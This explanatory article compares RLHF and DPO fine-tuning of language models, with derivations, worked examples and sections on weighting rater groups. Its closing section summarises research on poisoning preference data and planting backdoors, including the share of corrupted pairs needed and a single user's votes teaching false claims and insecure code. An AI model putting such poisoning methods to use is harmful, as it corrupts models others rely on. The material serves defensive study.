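# RLHF and DPO compared: safety and controllability of fine-tuned models

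## How RLHF and DPO turn preferences into a fine-tuned model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tune a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them after pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can reproduce the good advice, bad advice and abuse found in internet text, so prediction alone does not make it helpful or careful. Preference training makes the answers that people favour more likely. In RLHF, developers first train a second network, the reward model, to score answers roughly as people would, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. In DPO, the language model learns directly from the judgements, without a separate scoring network.

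Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used RLHF to make InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. People who compared answers preferred those from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A year later, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), based mainly at Stanford University, introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They showed that, under certain assumptions, minimising a single loss on the preference judgements leads to the same optimal model that RLHF aims for. Some writers count DPO as a kind of RLHF, but here RLHF means only the two-stage method with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

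A fine-tuned model is safe if its answers do not cause harm or help anyone to cause it. Evaluators usually measure this with a safety rate, the share of answers to risky prompts that they judge safe, although a model that refused everything would score perfectly. Controllability is a property of the training process. It is the extent to which developers can inspect what the training teaches the model, change one part of that on purpose, and predict the result. Controllability does not guarantee safety, because developers can train for the wrong behaviour, and it is not strictly required for safety, because a process that nobody can inspect may produce a safe model by luck.

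### A preference pair on a risky prompt

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off poisonous gas when mixed. The user may be a worried parent or someone who wants to make the gas. Answer A names the products to keep apart and explains what to do after accidental exposure. Answer B gives quantities for filling a closed room.

Before anyone compares answers, the team normally runs supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to a set of prompts and the pretrained model learns to imitate them. OpenAI's contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, the model that preference training will change. One can regard the policy as a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, and both RLHF and DPO discourage the policy from moving far from it.

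The team then has the model generate two answers to the cleaning question, A and B, and shows them to a rater, who may be a paid annotator, a user of the product or another AI model. The rater prefers A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair, which both RLHF and DPO use as training data.

A preference pair records that the rater preferred A to B, but not why, by how much, or whether A is safe. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert stresses that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer shown may be wrong. Preferences also depend on the instructions given to raters. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling InstructGPT's training data, then reversed that order for the final evaluation. On the cleaning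 question, the instruction to put helpfulness first could lead a conscientious rater to prefer B.

### RLHF, first stage: the reward model

To get from "A beat B" to a numerical score, RLHF borrows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring A depends on the gap between the two rewards:

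$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for disagreement among raters. The raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability, and DPO depends on this property.

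The reward model is usually a copy of the supervised model whose last layer outputs a single number in place of next-word probabilities. Its loss on one preference pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,A) - r_\phi(x,B)\big)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when A leads by 1 and rises to 1.31 when A trails by 1. Training changes the weights so as to lower the average loss over all pairs. Since the same weights score every answer to every prompt, a lesson from the cleaning question also shifts the scores of answers about pesticides or medicines. Developers rely on that spread, because no team can collect pairs for everything users will ask. It also means that a mistaken lesson spreads.

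OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which saves labour because four answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from one prompt as a unit. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for the 175-billion-parameter policy, partly to save computation and partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

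### RLHF, second stage: optimizing the policy

With a reward model in hand, the team could simply look for the policy whose answers score highest. That would be a mistake, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside that range. A policy under enough pressure will find odd answers that score well and serve nobody. This is reward over-optimization: the score keeps rising while the quality that people care about falls. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference model:

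$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Here, that is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for the answer to the reference model's. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the penalty, so a higher beta keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even where moving away would raise the score. The penalty protects against unreliable scores. Rafailov and colleagues point out that it also keeps answers varied, since without it the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

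Ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize this objective directly, because the policy generates answers by sampling discrete words. The classical solution is a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round, the current policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected score, so the algorithm can distinguish an unusually good answer from an ordinary answer to an easy prompt. PPO then makes better-than-expected answers more likely and worse ones less likely, while limiting how much each update can change the policy.

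Early in training, the policy may answer the cleaning question with something like B most of the time. Each such answer scores low and becomes slightly less likely. When an answer like A turns up, it scores high and becomes more likely. The policy never trains on the preference pair directly, and the pair affects it only through the reward model's scores. For the same reason, this stage can use prompts that no rater has seen. OpenAI's PPO run used about 31,000 customer prompts without human labels.

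Ouyang and colleagues initialized the value function from the reward model and subtracted the KL penalty at each token (a word or part of one). They found that RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tasks, and they recovered most of the loss by mixing in updates on pretraining text. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new preference pairs on the latest policy's answers, training a new reward model and running PPO again, although most of the pairs in this study came from the supervised models.

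### DPO: the same objective without the reward model

DPO starts from the objective that RLHF maximizes and derives a formula for the best policy without running PPO.

The first step is to solve for that policy. Write the KL penalty out as an average of log ratios and divide everything by $-\beta$. Maximizing the objective then amounts to minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

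The denominator is the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. These products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each of them by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

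The quantity to minimize now equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on the policy. The KL term is at least zero, and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the optimal policy is $\pi^*$, the reference model reweighted by reward. Researchers knew this result long before DPO but could make little direct use of it, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which has far too many terms to compute.

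Next, turn the formula round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The troublesome sum is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both. Subtract one reward from the other and it cancels. What remains is the probability that a rater prefers A, in terms of quantities that a computer can read off two language models:

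$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

Finally, replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and choose its weights $\theta$ to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)$$

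averaged over all preference pairs, with A standing for the preferred answer in each. It has the same form as the reward model's loss. In the place of the score $r_\phi$ stands $\beta \log \big(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$, which is the implicit reward: the score that a DPO-trained model assigns to an answer by having made it more or less likely than the reference model does. The subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this. How well the implicit reward works as a measuring tool is a separate matter.

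The team runs both answers to the cleaning question through the policy and the reference model, adds up the log probabilities of their words, and computes the loss in a few lines of code. The update raises the log probability of A and lowers that of B, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is one half. The weight falls to about 0.05 when A's implicit reward is 3 higher than B's, and rises to about 0.95 when it is 3 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

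The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert warns that training can cause an effect known as likelihood displacement, in which the probability of the preferred answer falls, but more slowly than that of the other answer, and the lost probability moves to answers that no rater compared.

### A worked example

Suppose the model can give only answers A and B to the cleaning question. The reference model gives A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B, and beta is 0.5, so A's probability is multiplied by $e^{1/0.5} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ and B's by 1.

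| | Answer A (warning) | Answer B (quantities) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 |
| Probability after reweighting | 1.478 | 0.800 |
| Optimal policy (divided by the sum, 2.278) | 0.649 | 0.351 |
| Implicit reward, 0.5 × log(optimal ÷ reference) | 0.588 | −0.412 |

The implicit rewards differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards of 1 and 0 do, but each is 0.412 lower than the true reward. This offset is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the term that cancelled, and it varies from prompt to prompt. We therefore can't conclude from an implicit reward of 0.6 on one question and 0.3 on another that the first answer is better. Scores from an ordinary reward model have a similar weakness, because pairwise comparisons don't fix the level of the scores on each prompt.

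DPO reaches the same policy from the preferences alone, without being given the rewards of 1 and 0. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of raters prefer A. If very many raters judge the pair and split in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, which happens when the policy gives A with probability 0.649. If every rater chooses A, however, the loss has no lowest point and keeps shrinking as the gap widens. The same is true of the loss for a reward model fitted to those unanimous judgements.

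The safety concern is that even with flawless rewards and perfect optimization, the policy still gives B, the answer with the quantities, 35 times in 100. Beta determines how often this happens. With beta at 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, B's share falls to about 1 in 5,500. With beta at 1, A's share rises only to 0.40, and the optimal policy still favours the dangerous answer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, base an objection on cases like this last one. When the reference model favours the worse answer by a log-probability margin larger than the reward gap divided by beta, the RLHF optimum also favours that answer. They conclude that RLHF and DPO then have different objectives. That seems too strong for the two-answer case, because with unlimited judgements the DPO loss is lowest at 0.40, which is also the RLHF optimum. But they are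 right to warn that DPO's loss can fall steadily while the policy still gives the rejected answer the higher probability, so a team cannot tell from the loss curve alone that the model has become safe.

### When the two methods share an optimum

Under this derivation, RLHF and DPO are guaranteed to produce the same policy only if several conditions hold. Raters' choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model (or the Plackett-Luce model, its extension to full rankings). The reference model must give every answer a nonzero probability, since the log ratios are otherwise undefined, and beta must be positive. Both methods must use the same reference model and the same beta. The reward model must be able to represent the true rewards, and the policy must be able to represent $\pi^*$. There must also be enough data, and the optimization must reach the lowest possible loss.

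Under these conditions, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) prove in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that RLHF and DPO do equally well. Real networks and datasets satisfy the conditions only roughly. RLHF can do better when the policy cannot represent the optimum, and DPO can do better when the reward model is the weak part. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example of the first case in which DPO even lowers the expected reward.

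Although the two methods share an optimum, they learn from different data. DPO in its original form is offline, learning from a fixed set of answers that another model may have written months earlier. PPO is online, learning from answers the current policy has just produced. If the policy picks up a bad habit halfway through training, PPO will generate examples of it, and the reward model can give them low scores. Offline DPO can penalize the habit only if it appears in the old pairs. The methods also control drift from the reference model differently. In DPO, as Lambert explains, the dataset and the chosen beta determine how far the policy ends up from that model, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the KL penalty during training.

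This difference is separate from whether a method uses a reward model. In online versions of DPO, the current policy writes new answers and a rater or another model compares them. And a reward model trained only once, on old pairs, can become outdated even while PPO gives it new answers to score.

### The dispute of 2023

When the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups outside the large companies were struggling to reproduce RLHF. DPO let them train on preferences with a single loss and no reinforcement learning. The paper tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. The dialogue experiment used a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness but measured only how helpful the answers were. The ready-made PPO model in that experiment did no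 better than its untuned base model, so the researchers had to use the best of 128 answers, ranked by reward score, as a rough stand-in for PPO. The paper therefore showed that DPO worked but gave little evidence about which method produces the safer model.

Researchers took several months to adopt DPO, partly because it turned out to need unusually low learning rates. That autumn, two open models trained with it, Zephyr-Beta and the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2, performed well, and researchers began to argue over whether preference training needs reinforcement learning at all. Lambert's *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, written for Interconnects that December, records the exchanges. On 21 November Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, argued that DPO is poorly suited to initial training on real data because it lacks exploration and a reward. DPO's inventors replied with modifications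 and new experiments. On 29 November Sasha Rush asked whether PPO was "inherently necessary".

The evidence at the time was inconclusive. Starling's developers reported that DPO barely improved their starting model, but that model had already gone through another form of offline preference training. PPO did slightly better than DPO in an Nvidia comparison, but Lambert thought the learning rate was high for DPO. He attributed the success of Zephyr and Tülu more to data and settings than to the choice of algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he later judged that DPO was slightly behind reinforcement learning in several controlled comparisons, and that developers of leading models kept using DPO because it is simple and quick to iterate on.

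In December 2023, Lambert's list of open questions began with whether stable, large-scale RLHF depends on training the reward model separately from the policy. He reported from conversations with the leading laboratories that they did train the two separately. The claim that RLHF is easier to control is based on this separation. Because the reward model is a distinct object, a team can test it on risky prompts before the policy learns anything from it. The team can also use the reward model's scores to filter out suspect data, retrain the reward model when the rules change, or give more weight to a separate safety score.

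DPO's defenders answer that each extra part is another thing that can go wrong. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) repeats the original argument that dropping the reward model and reinforcement learning makes the work much simpler and the training more stable. A team that can easily repeat a run and get the same result also has a kind of control. With either method, a team can read, correct or delete the preference pairs before training starts.

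## Deciding whose preferences count and removing bad feedback

A team that buys or collects preference pairs is deciding whose judgement its model will learn. According to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, vendors organise the annotators and deliver comparisons in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks, and one of the smaller contracts costs around $500,000. Some companies also collect choices from users, who pick between two answers or click a thumbs-up. Professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and Lambert notes that this raises questions about who these people are and how their workplace affects their choices.

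The team will eventually want to discount some of its raters. Some may have clicked at random to finish sooner, others may hold views that the product's rules forbid it to promote, and a few may be trying to corrupt the model. A common argument for RLHF is that it makes discounting raters easier, because every judgement passes through a reward model before it affects the policy. This argument conflates three different operations: deleting a group's data, reweighting groups, and scoring new answers on a group's behalf.

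Both RLHF and DPO let a team delete a group's preference pairs before training, since doing so needs no reward model. Lambert says teams should expect to throw away a larger share of a vendor's early batches because of quality problems. After a deletion, an RLHF team retrains its reward model and runs PPO again, while a DPO team repeats a single training run.

To reweight groups with RLHF, the team trains a separate reward model on each group's preference pairs and adds up the scores, using weights it chooses. If it later wants to give nurses more say than other raters, it changes a weight and repeats only the reinforcement learning. It can also use one group's reward model to estimate how that group would score new answers. Before a release, for instance, it could do this for raters in Nigeria on ten thousand answers that no Nigerian has read. RLHF arguably has an advantage in reweighting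 and scoring, although DPO has partial substitutes for both.

None of this works unless the data record who made each choice. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many teams new to RLHF avoid the problem by using feedback from AI models or somebody else's reward model. The argument for RLHF rests on having a reward model, but a team that uses somebody else's cannot remove any rater's judgements from it. The team would have more control over whose preferences count if it used DPO with a well-labelled dataset.

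### Two groups that disagree

In another version of the household cleaner example, both answers aim to prevent harm. Answer C names the products that react with each other and the gas each combination gives off. Answer D tells the user never to mix cleaners and gives the number of a poison helpline. Ordinary users (Group 1) make up 70% of the raters and prefer C with probability 0.9. The other 30% are toxicologists (Group 2), who prefer C with probability 0.2 because they worry that it tells a would-be poisoner what to buy.

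If the team pools all the pairs, C wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 of them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability $p$ corresponds to a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so the pooled data give C a lead of 0.80. Group 1 alone gives 2.20 and group 2 alone gives −1.39. If the team trains two reward models and averages their scores, weighted by group size, the lead is 0.7 × 2.20 − 0.3 × 1.39 = 1.12.

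The table shows what the optimal policy then does, assuming beta is 0.5 and the reference model gives C and D equally often. The last two columns give the chance that the policy's answer is the one a random member of the group would pick.

| Whose pairs count | Lead of C over D | Policy gives C | Group 1 gets its choice | Group 2 gets its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 only | 2.20 | 99% | 89% | 21% |
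| Two reward models, averaged 70:30 | 1.12 | 90% | 82% | 26% |
| All pairs pooled | 0.80 | 83% | 77% | 30% |
| Group 2 only | −1.39 | 6% | 15% | 76% |

Excluding group 2 raises group 1's satisfaction by 12 percentage points compared with pooling and lowers group 2's by about 9. Because group 1 is larger, the average over all raters rises from 63% to 69%. A team that measured only overall satisfaction would therefore conclude that excluding the toxicologists had improved the model.

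Group 2 does worse with its own reward model than under pooling. Averaging rewards gives extra influence to the group whose choices are more consistent, which here is group 1. Group 2 would need 61% of the weight, twice its share of the raters, for C and D to tie. Separate reward models let a team see and set the weights, but they protect a minority only if someone chooses weights that do.

With other numbers, the minority gains from averaging. Suppose three quarters of the raters prefer C with probability 0.7, and the toxicologists, now a quarter, choose it only 2% of the time. Pooling puts C ahead, with 53% of the choices. Averaging the two reward models, weighted by group size, puts D ahead by 0.34. It isn't obvious which is right. The toxicologists may be almost unanimous because they can see a serious danger, in which case pooling hides it. But a Bradley-Terry reward measures how consistently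 people choose, which is a poor guide to how much the choice matters, since raters can also be unanimous about a spelling mistake.

Beta also affects how often a minority view appears in the model's answers. In the original example, 31% of all recorded choices went to D. The policy gives D exactly that often with a beta of 1, but only about once in 3,000 times with a beta of 0.1. This happens with both RLHF and DPO because they have the same optimum.

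### Objections to excluding a group

The figures could be the same if the toxicologists in group 2 were replaced by a block of accounts whose owners want the model to stop giving useful safety information. Whether to exclude the group depends on its members' reasons for their choices, which preference pairs don't record.

Excluding raters is easiest to justify when their work is poor because they choose at random, misread the instructions, or lack the knowledge that a medical or legal question demands. Excluding them by country, age or opinion is harder to justify, because members of the excluded group will still use the product, and the model will have learned to answer them as other people would like. Filtering by group is also imprecise. Deleting group 2 removes the one in five of its choices that went to C, while the one in ten choices for D in group 1 stay in the data. Filtering by a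 trait also requires the team to collect and keep personal information about its raters.

Exclusion can also remove safety knowledge. If the team removes the toxicologists' feedback, the model may get worse at questions about other poisons. A narrower rule does less damage. For example, the team could count only toxicologists' preferences on questions about poisons and everybody's on questions about travel. Both RLHF and DPO allow this because it only requires choosing which pairs to keep.

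Some biases appear in every group of raters, so changing which groups are included will not remove them. Lambert lists several that are common in preference data: raters favour longer answers, certain formatting styles, particular openings, and answers that flatter or agree with them. A reward model may also have measurable demographic biases that nobody selected for.

### One reward model for each group

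*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to make RLHF fairer by using separate reward models. They first measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, with GPT-4 simulating the raters from written descriptions of what each group liked. When the two groups were the same size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was twice as large as the other, accuracy on the smaller group fell to 49%, and when it was ten times as large, to 42%, which is worse than chance. Accuracy on the larger group stayed near 72%.

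Their remedy has two parts. The first finds the groups when nobody has labelled them. The team chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats. In the test, this sorted all the simulated raters correctly by the fourth round. So a team doesn't strictly need to record anyone's country or age, but it does need to know which pairs came from the same person and have enough pairs from each. The test was also easy, with two groups of equal size and sharply different tastes.

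The second part is a rule for combining the scores. In each round, the algorithm works out which group's reward is currently lowest and runs a PPO update to raise it:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $u$ runs over the groups. The rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. Chakraborty and colleagues tried it on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with three pairs of opposed groups, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of the original model. Ordinary RLHF on data with a ten-to-one majority won 45% or 46% of these comparisons by the minority's standards, so the training had made the model slightly worse for them. The max-min version won between 56% and 60%. The majority lost little or nothing. GPT-4 judged answers to only 50 prompts,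 too few for a difference of two or three points to mean much, but the gap for the minority appeared in all three pairs.

In a smaller experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted short text. Max-min training achieved both. The result is modest because a review can easily be both positive and short, whereas an answer to the cleaning question can't both name the gases and leave them out.

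Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for RLHF with one reward model. They compare the resulting policy with one trained for a single group, and show that the shared policy is worse for that group by at least some amount, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The same reasoning should apply to DPO, because it fits the same pooled probabilities. Separate reward models don't solve the problem if everybody still gets the same policy, because two groups that want opposite answers can't both get the one they prefer.

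Another problem with the max-min rule is that it has to compare reward levels across groups, which pairwise comparisons do not determine. In the cleaning example, suppose the team sets the reward of D to zero for both groups. Group 2 is then worse off whenever the policy gives C, and the max-min policy gives C only 6% of the time. If the team instead sets the reward of C to zero, group 1 is worse off, and the policy gives C 99% of the time. If the rewards average zero within each group, the policy gives C half the time. The preference pairs are identical in all three cases. A team using this method therefore has to choose a common zero point, and that choice can affect the policy more than the preference data does.

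*MPO* (2025) criticises MaxMin-RLHF because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and because using several reward models with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. It proposes mixing preferences by post-processing instead. With MaxMin-RLHF, a team that chose RLHF for control would gain more control over how different groups' preferences count, but its training would be less predictable.

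### What the direct methods offer

A DPO team can reweight groups by counting their pairs more or less heavily in the loss. In the cleaning example, weighting group 1 at 79% and group 2 at 21% produces a lead of 1.12, the same as averaging the two reward models. But a question where the groups disagree differently would need different weights to match the average, so weighted DPO can't fully reproduce a weighted sum of reward models.

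Two DPO models can, at least on paper. Suppose the team trains one on each group's pairs, with the same reference model and the same beta. The implicit rewards are then log ratios, and averaging them 70:30 amounts to multiplying the two policies:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)^{0.7}\;\pi_2(y\mid x)^{0.3}$$

In the example, the first policy gives C 99% of the time and the second 6%. The mixture gives it 90% of the time, the same as RLHF with the averaged reward models. The team could also change the weights without retraining. But as in the derivation of DPO, turning the product into proper probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer. Real systems would have to approximate this, for instance by mixing the models' predictions word by word. They would also have to run both models for every user.

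*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the max-min idea to direct methods. The method computes the DPO loss separately for each group and minimises the largest. To do this, the algorithm keeps a weight for every group. After each training example, it raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that depends on the loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to 1, and then updates the policy using the new weight. It also corrects for group size, so that having few pairs doesn't put a small group at a disadvantage.

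For the cleaning question with a single shared policy, this method would raise group 2's weight from 30% to 57%. At that weight, the two losses are equal, C's lead is zero, and each group gets its choice half the time. That is a large improvement for group 2, but the average over all raters falls to 50%, the lowest of any arrangement except counting only group 2. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective may be too conservative and offer a version with an adjustable compromise between the worst-off group and the average.

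Their full method also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the policy can learn to give C to ordinary users and D to toxicologists. Both groups then do better than under most shared policies. But the product has to identify each user's group, and on a risky question, a user who wants the more detailed answer can falsely claim to belong to the group that receives it.

There is little evidence from language models. Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, they treated a country's most popular option as the preferred answer and a random other option as the rejected one. They used a variant of DPO called identity preference optimization, which aims for a fixed margin between the two answers. Group-robust training improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed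 the differences between countries. If the group numbers follow the paper's order of countries, the worst-served were Egypt and Japan, which had more data than India or China. The starting model was already poor at predicting their choices, so collecting more pairs might not have helped. The experiment tested only whether the model ranked survey options correctly, not whether the text it wrote was safe.

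Ramesh and colleagues say the method brings little benefit when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn. When they are not, it carries a risk, because it gives more weight to groups with high loss, and random or hostile choices also produce high loss. The max-min version of RLHF has a similar weakness. Before using either method, the team should be confident that the worst-served group is a neglected minority and not a set of bad accounts.

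### Deliberately corrupted feedback

Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Some attackers try to make the model harmful in general. Others plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a particular trigger.

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained three open models of about 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which contain 42,537 pairs. They report that corrupting 0.5% of the pairs, roughly 212, was enough to plant a backdoor with DPO, whereas PPO had required at least 4%. These figures suggest that poisoning DPO takes at most an eighth of the share of corrupted data that PPO requires.

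The two numbers don't measure the same thing. Pathmanathan and colleagues took the PPO figure from an earlier study by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr. The 0.5% applies only to an attacker who chose pairs for their influence on the model, which required access to a trained copy of it. When the attacker chose pairs at random, attacking DPO also required corrupting 4% to 5% of them. In a direct comparison with 10% of pairs corrupted at random, PPO and DPO did about equally badly.

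Poisoning 0.5% of the data also does not work equally well on all three models. On Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% influential pairs, after five passes through the data, and at 3.43 with 4% random ones. On Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, the 0.5% had only about half the effect of the random 4%, as measured by a reward model trained on clean data. With 1% influential pairs, the attack came close to or exceeded the effect of the random 4% on all three models. So a well-informed attacker probably needs only about a quarter as many poisoned pairs against DPO as one who picks them at random.

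PPO may be less exposed to such an attacker. Rando and Tramèr found that a comparable way of choosing pairs did not make their attack on PPO more efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF provide some protection, which is plausible because PPO never trains the policy directly on a corrupted pair. But they left the search for the pairs most damaging to PPO to future work. They showed that DPO is vulnerable to someone with inside access, but not that it is more vulnerable than RLHF to careless or malicious raters who lack that access.

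Backdoors were much easier to plant than general harmfulness. Without a trigger, even corrupting influential pairs took 25% of the data to match the effect of corrupting 50% at random. The DPO models were more vulnerable with a lower beta and with more passes through the data, so a team that distrusts its feedback has reason to use a higher beta and fewer passes.

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, reach a conclusion that points the other way. They ask how many extra pairs an attacker must add to a clean dataset to push the trained policy close to a target of the attacker's choice. For DPO, they prove a lower bound that amounts to

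$$n_{\mathrm{DPO}}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{\xi}\Big(\lVert\theta^\dagger-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\rVert-\sqrt{\epsilon}\Big)^2-\bar n$$

Here $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the weights of the target policy and the reference model, $\epsilon$ is the tolerance that defines a successful attack, $\bar n$ is the number of clean pairs, and $\xi$ is a constant of about 0.28. Nika and colleagues compare this with the number of pairs that is sure to be enough against RLHF. As the target moves away from the reference model, attacking DPO becomes harder relative to attacking RLHF. They conclude that DPO tends more strongly to stay near the reference model under attack.

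This bound is of limited practical use to a team because it depends on $\lambda$, the strength of an extra penalty on the distance between the policy's weights and the reference model's. Nika and colleagues add this penalty to the DPO loss. Ordinary DPO has no such penalty, and with $\lambda$ at zero the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. It is also negative when the clean dataset is large. With $\lambda$ at 1 and a dataset the size of Anthropic's, the target would have to lie more than about 109 units from the reference model for the bound to be positive. The proof uses log-linear models, whose log odds depend linearly on their weights, unlike a full neural network's. In these models, a change that large could shift the log odds between two answers by more than 200. The proof also assumes that the attacker adds new pairs, while Pathmanathan and colleagues studied corrupted labels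 on existing ones.

The theory and the experiments may be compatible. A model with a backdoor behaves like the clean model on nearly every prompt, so the attacker's target might lie close to the reference model, where the theorem offers DPO no protection. It could be hard to make DPO produce a thoroughly different model and still be easy to corrupt the model's behavior on a few prompts. Neither study establishes that RLHF is the safer choice for a team with untrusted raters.

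*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic threat for a team that learns from its own users. The attacker was a single user with no special access, who could only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The votes went into the next round of training along with ordinary data. That was enough to teach a 7-billion-parameter model false claims about imaginary animals and invented financial news, and to make it write insecure code more often. Most of the experiments used KTO, a direct method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, but the attack also worked with DPO.

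Hillel and colleagues also put poisoned examples directly into the data to find out how much preference training could change a model in principle. The model then chose the false statement in 97% of multiple-choice questions. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a team that looked only at standard benchmarks would not have noticed the poisoning.

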